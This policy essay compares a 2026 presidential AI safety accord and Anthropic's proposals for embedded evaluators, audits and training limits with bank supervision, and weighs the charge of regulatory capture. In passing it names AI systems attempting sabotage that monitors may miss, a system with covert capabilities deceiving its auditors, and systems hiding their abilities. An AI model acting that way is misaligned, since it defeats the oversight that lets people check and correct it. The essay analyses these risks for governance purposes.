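On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord that closely resembles a bank's lines of defence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Internal controls monitor what systems can do and how they behave. An internal team checks the controls, and an independent outsider assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

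The accord could improve on current practice, especially at companies with no internal audit. But its outside auditors would assess a company's controls, not the risk model behind them. An auditor could pass monitors that caught every sabotage attempt they were designed to catch, even if the company had misjudged which attempts an AI system was likely to make.

The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

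In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who may do the work. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the United States set up a body to inspect the auditors of public companies. California's register is a start on something similar, but the accord has nothing like it.

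### Evaluators as bank supervisors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more demanding arrangements in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and asked governments to require the same of other leading companies. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished systems and how the company trains them. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent.

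The comparison between Anthropic's evaluators and bank examiners is right about access, since someone who works inside a company can notice problems that its reports leave out. It is weaker on authority, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there and work for a government agency that can order changes, while Anthropic's evaluators are there only by agreement.

The comparison is also weaker because Anthropic picked METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its individual examiner. Banks do have some choice over which agency supervises them, and this has caused trouble. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. AI companies that could choose freely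 from a register of auditors could likewise look for a lenient one.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation have become stronger over the year. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace progress in general. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger system to help build the next one.

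The power to block training would do the most to make the comparison with banks accurate, because a reviewer's finding could then have consequences that the company had not agreed to. If officials could use this power only after a dangerous test result, a company with poor tests might never face it. To address model risk, they would also need to be able to use it when a reviewer finds that the argument for safety is unsound.

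### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's plan has little support in Washington. Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for it outside Anthropic in a National Review post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry or one company in it has bent regulation to serve its own interests.

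The charge has some merit. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a thorough review costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. A limit on how fast every company could develop AI could also help the leading company stay ahead.

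On the other hand, the existing state laws exempt most small companies through a revenue threshold. A mandatory wait after building a much stronger system would first affect the companies with the strongest systems, including Anthropic. The proposals would also let outsiders look for embarrassing facts inside the company that proposed them.

The charge is therefore a better argument about who should write the rules and supply the staff than about whether anyone should check risk models. Congress could adopt the checking in Amodei's outline without the speed limits. It could also let a public body choose the reviewers and charge companies in proportion to their revenue. The OCC already funds itself in a similar way, mainly through fees that rise with a bank's size.

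### What an auditor would audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) offers the most developed alternative to government examiners. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published it as he launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes AI auditing. In the audits the paper describes, auditors use deep access to a company's confidential information to verify its safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They also examine AI systems that only the company's staff use, and how the company makes decisions about safety.

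This definition is wide enough to include the risk model, because "the risk is very low" is a safety claim. But under the Illinois law, an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without checking whether the resulting rating was right.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI. It involves some outside testing with limited access and is similar to what leading companies already allow, according to Fortune (2026). The baseline would therefore mainly affect companies that now allow no outside testing. An auditor would probably need a higher level to test a claim like Anthropic's Claim 1, that its systems lack strong covert capabilities,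 because a system with those capabilities might itself deceive the auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own body, accepts outside assessment on narrower terms. According to its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. Bank regulators would agree, since they expect a bank to validate its models before an examiner arrives. But the forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

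An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems in AI risk management into three groups: those on which experts have no consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it well. They propose no solutions, but their grouping helps show what an examiner could demand today.

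The last group includes keeping a list of every place where a company's system runs, checking that the filters are on in each, and offering survey answers below 50%. A regulator could require all of these now. Nobody yet has an agreed way to measure whether a system is hiding its abilities, so a certificate on that point would mean little. For such claims, a regulator could instead require the company to publish its method, let a second team try a different one, and explain any difference between the results.

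### How AI companies differ from banks

The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, so an examiner who doubts a 2% default forecast can compare it with forecasts at banks with similar borrowers. An examiner of AI companies would have only a handful to compare, and they may all make the same mistake. But close supervision of so few companies would be affordable. A team of 30 at each of six companies would total 180 people, fewer than the number two of the largest banks might together need to validate their own models.

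Finding 180 qualified people would be harder than paying them. Such people change jobs quickly. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, according to its credits, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. Banking has the same problem, and US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI would protect examiners' independence, but it might deter some of the few people who could do the job.

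Bank examiners see almost everything and publish little of it. The public can tolerate this because examiners can act on what they find. An AI regulator with the same access could see the evidence that companies now redact. But while the methods for judging that evidence are unsettled, the regulator would do better to publish the reasons for its decisions and withhold only the details that would help an attacker or a rival developer.

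AI also changes faster than laws do. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that laws such as California's verification act become outdated almost immediately. The Illinois audits will begin 18 months after the governor signed the law. If a company releases a new system every three months, a yearly audit will come too late for most of its systems.

This objection applies more strongly to rules about particular tests or amounts of computing power than to rules about who checks an argument. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, through large changes in how banks built models, because it called for competent and independent criticism and left the techniques to the banks. An AI law could likewise require a new review whenever a company decides to rely on a new or changed risk model, whatever the date.

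The last difference is that most of the harm from a mistaken AI risk model could fall on people outside the company, so a standard's definition of risk matters. Ziosi and colleagues chose to build on a safety standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. They decided against using the general standard for this purpose. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and a company could satisfy that definition while considering mainly its own interests.

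Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and correctly estimates a 0.1% chance that its system causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, but the owners' expected loss by at most $0.25 billion. Even if validators confirmed these figures, the company would still have a financial reason to skip the safeguard unless someone outside the company could require it.
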